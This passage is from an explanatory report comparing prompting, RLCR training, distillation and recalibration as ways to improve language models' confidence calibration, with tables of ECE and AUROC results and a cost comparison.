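| Questions | Ordinary prompt | Distribution prompt | RLCR, ordinary prompt | RLCR, distribution prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 0.224, 0.663 | 0.044, 0.672 | 0.091, 0.672 | 0.038, 0.763 |
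| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.243, 0.764 | 0.091, 0.773 | 0.174, 0.668 | 0.052, 0.800 |
| MedXpertQA (hard medical exam) | 0.808, 0.548 | 0.472, 0.564 | 0.688, 0.532 | 0.451, 0.551 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 0.647, 0.642 | 0.322, 0.714 | 0.054, 0.838 | 0.029, 0.851 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | 0.612, 0.647 | 0.340, 0.648 | 0.454, 0.646 | 0.156, 0.644 |

The prompt alone gave a lower ECE than the trained model with the ordinary prompt on four of the five sets, including MedQA, one of the two sets used for training. Training gave a clearly lower ECE on HotpotQA, where it also raised AUROC by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the prompt. On the other four sets, neither change alone raised AUROC by more than 0.02, and training lowered it by 0.10 on MMLU-Pro. Using both gave the lowest ECE on every set.

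For this model, the prompt mostly changed the level of confidence, while training greatly improved discrimination on one of the two kinds of question. The distribution prompt improved discrimination more with GPT-4.1, raising average AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760 on the multiple-choice sets and from 0.679 to 0.718 on the open-ended ones. The prompt contains nothing about any particular question, so this is some of the best evidence for the elicitation view. But it also makes the model work through the alternatives, and the additional reasoning may matter more than the format.

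Some of the improvement in ECE comes from making the probabilities add up to 1. When Wang, Ma and Liu removed that requirement, Qwen3-4B's average ECE on the multiple-choice sets rose from 0.202 to 0.391. When software then divided each number by the total, ECE fell to 0.145, lower than when the model made the adjustment itself, but AUROC was worse, at 0.645 instead of 0.670. The software did best on the hardest set but worse than the model on the other two. The study didn't test a formula fitted to graded answers, which could have lowered ECE further.

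A longer prompt can produce worse calibration. The same researchers tried Damani and colleagues' detailed RLCR prompt, which asks the model to consider alternatives and list its uncertainties. Without training, Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.455 with that prompt and 0.322 with the distribution prompt, although the detailed prompt gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.739 against 0.714).

The distribution prompt lowered accuracy on competition maths from 73.4% to 67.0%, raised ECE from 0.239 to 0.305 and lowered AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. A maths problem has one answer that the model reaches step by step, so asking for a list of candidates may disrupt its reasoning. RLCR training with the same prompt reversed all three changes, with accuracy at 74.0%, ECE at 0.205 and AUROC at 0.775.

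The benefit of training also depended on the training questions. After training on MedCaseReasoning instead of HotpotQA, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.582 with the ordinary prompt. Its ECE was 0.322 with the distribution prompt and no training.

Prompts helped less in other studies. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on questions about medical images. The only prompts that consistently improved calibration were those that asked for several candidate answers, which resemble the distribution prompt. Repeated sampling worked better than stated confidence but took more compute.

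*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tried adding three examples to the prompt. On trivia, the Brier score got slightly worse for all three models tested, with Qwen3-8B's rising from 0.246 to 0.272. On school maths, it improved slightly for all three. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations scored 0.116 on the same trivia questions without changing the model's weights. These scores seem to compare confidence with the success rate over repeated attempts, since random confidence scores 0.29 here but would score 0.33 if compared with single right or wrong answers.

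### The main results side by side

Each row in the next table compares two conditions within one study. The last column shows whether the study also tried post hoc recalibration and, where possible, the resulting ECE. J is the score for choosing which questions to decline, and MCIP is mean confidence on wrong answers.

| Change | Source | Model and task | Before → after | Discrimination | Recalibration baseline |
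|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presented as the user's | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six open models, MMLU, percentages | ECE 0.61 → 0.43 | Not measured | No |
| Payoffs and honesty principles | *I-CALM* | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | ECE 0.17 → 0.10 | J 0.48 → 0.44 | No |
| Distribution prompt | Wang, Ma and Liu | Qwen3-4B, five sets | ECE 0.22–0.81 → 0.04–0.47 | AUROC +0.00 to +0.07 | No |
| Bug-finding prompt | Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, software tasks | ECE 0.42 → 0.30 | AUROC 0.58 → 0.55 | Platt scaling, 0.01 |
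| Record of 50 graded answers | Fang and colleagues | Four models, three sets | ECE 0.31 → 0.28 | AUROC 0.64 → 0.66 | No |
| Prompted search | Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, search queries | MCIP 0.88 → 0.90 | Not reported | No |
| Activation steering | Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | ECE 0.15 → 0.04 | Not reported | No |
| Instruction tuning and chat template | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six open models, MMLU, percentages | ECE 0.39 → 0.61 | Not measured | No |
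| Reinforcement learning for correctness | Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | ECE 0.40 → 0.46 | AUROC 0.54 → 0.50 | Second model, 0.24 |
| RLCR | Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | ECE 0.40 → 0.21 | AUROC 0.54 → 0.68 | Second model, 0.24 |
| RLCR, ordinary prompt | Wang, Ma and Liu | Qwen3-4B, five sets | ECE 0.22–0.81 → 0.05–0.69 | AUROC −0.10 to +0.20 | No |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, non-maths subjects | ECE 0.47 → 0.18 | AUROC 0.66 → 0.71 | No |
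| Calibration reward added to search training | Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA-Verified | ECE 0.61 → 0.19 | AUROC 0.70 → 0.76 | Only an unfitted temperature |
| Distillation from a better-informed teacher | Zhang, Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, science | ECE 0.59 → 0.49 | Not comparable | No |
| Distillation with a probe's labels | Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, new factual sets | ECE 0.54 → 0.11 | AUROC 0.72 → 0.78 | Isotonic regression, 0.27 |

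The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues isn't in the table because its main results are profits and acceptance rates.

Only two of the studies compared their own method with a properly fitted formula, and they got opposite results. Platt scaling did far better than the bug-finding prompt, while the student model trained on a probe's labels did better than isotonic regression on new kinds of question. For most of the other rows, nobody knows how much of the fall in ECE a formula could have achieved with almost no effort.

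### Limits of the comparison

The rows aren't a ranking, because the models started with different ECEs. An ECE of 0.15 can't fall by 0.40, so methods tested on very overconfident models can show larger improvements. The studies also measured confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, right or wrong, while most of the others scored only the answer the model gave.

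The models in the training rows are small, with at most 14 billion weights except in instruction tuning, which covers models with up to 70 billion. Developers of the largest models rarely publish experiments in which they change only the training and measure calibration before and after. Comparing the methods on small models may put prompts at a disadvantage, because the same instruction sometimes helps larger models more. The distribution prompt raised average AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.11 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.01 for Qwen3-4B.

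Models of similar ability also differ in how readily they follow a prompt. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional characters rather than calibration, found that a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt a character at least as deeply as fine-tuning did. Claude Haiku 4.5 largely resisted the same prompt. If honesty instructions work similarly, a company can't assume that a prompt tested on one developer's model will work on another's.

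Comparisons favour training when the baseline model gets a weak prompt. Wang and colleagues, who developed CalibSFT, compared five reinforcement learning methods with and without their supervised round, but their main comparison doesn't include an untrained model with a strong prompt. Damani and colleagues did give their longer prompt to the model trained for correctness, and this lowered its ECE on new tasks. The results from Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that the distribution prompt might have lowered it further. Most studies of prompts have the opposite problem because they include no trained model.

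Cost depends on how long the company keeps the model and how many questions the model answers. A short instruction adds almost nothing to the price of an answer, but prompts that call for more reasoning raise it. The bug-finding prompt more than doubled the cost of a review, and Han and colleagues estimate that repeated sampling on hard reasoning questions takes about 100 times the compute of a single answer. Training has a large initial cost. The CalibSFT experiments, for example, used a machine with eight specialised processors. But training need not make each answer more expensive.

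Suppose a prompt adds one cent to the cost of every answer, while grading data and retraining would cost the tax company $20,000. Retraining becomes cheaper after two million answers. At 1,000 answers a day, that would take about five and a half years, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then.
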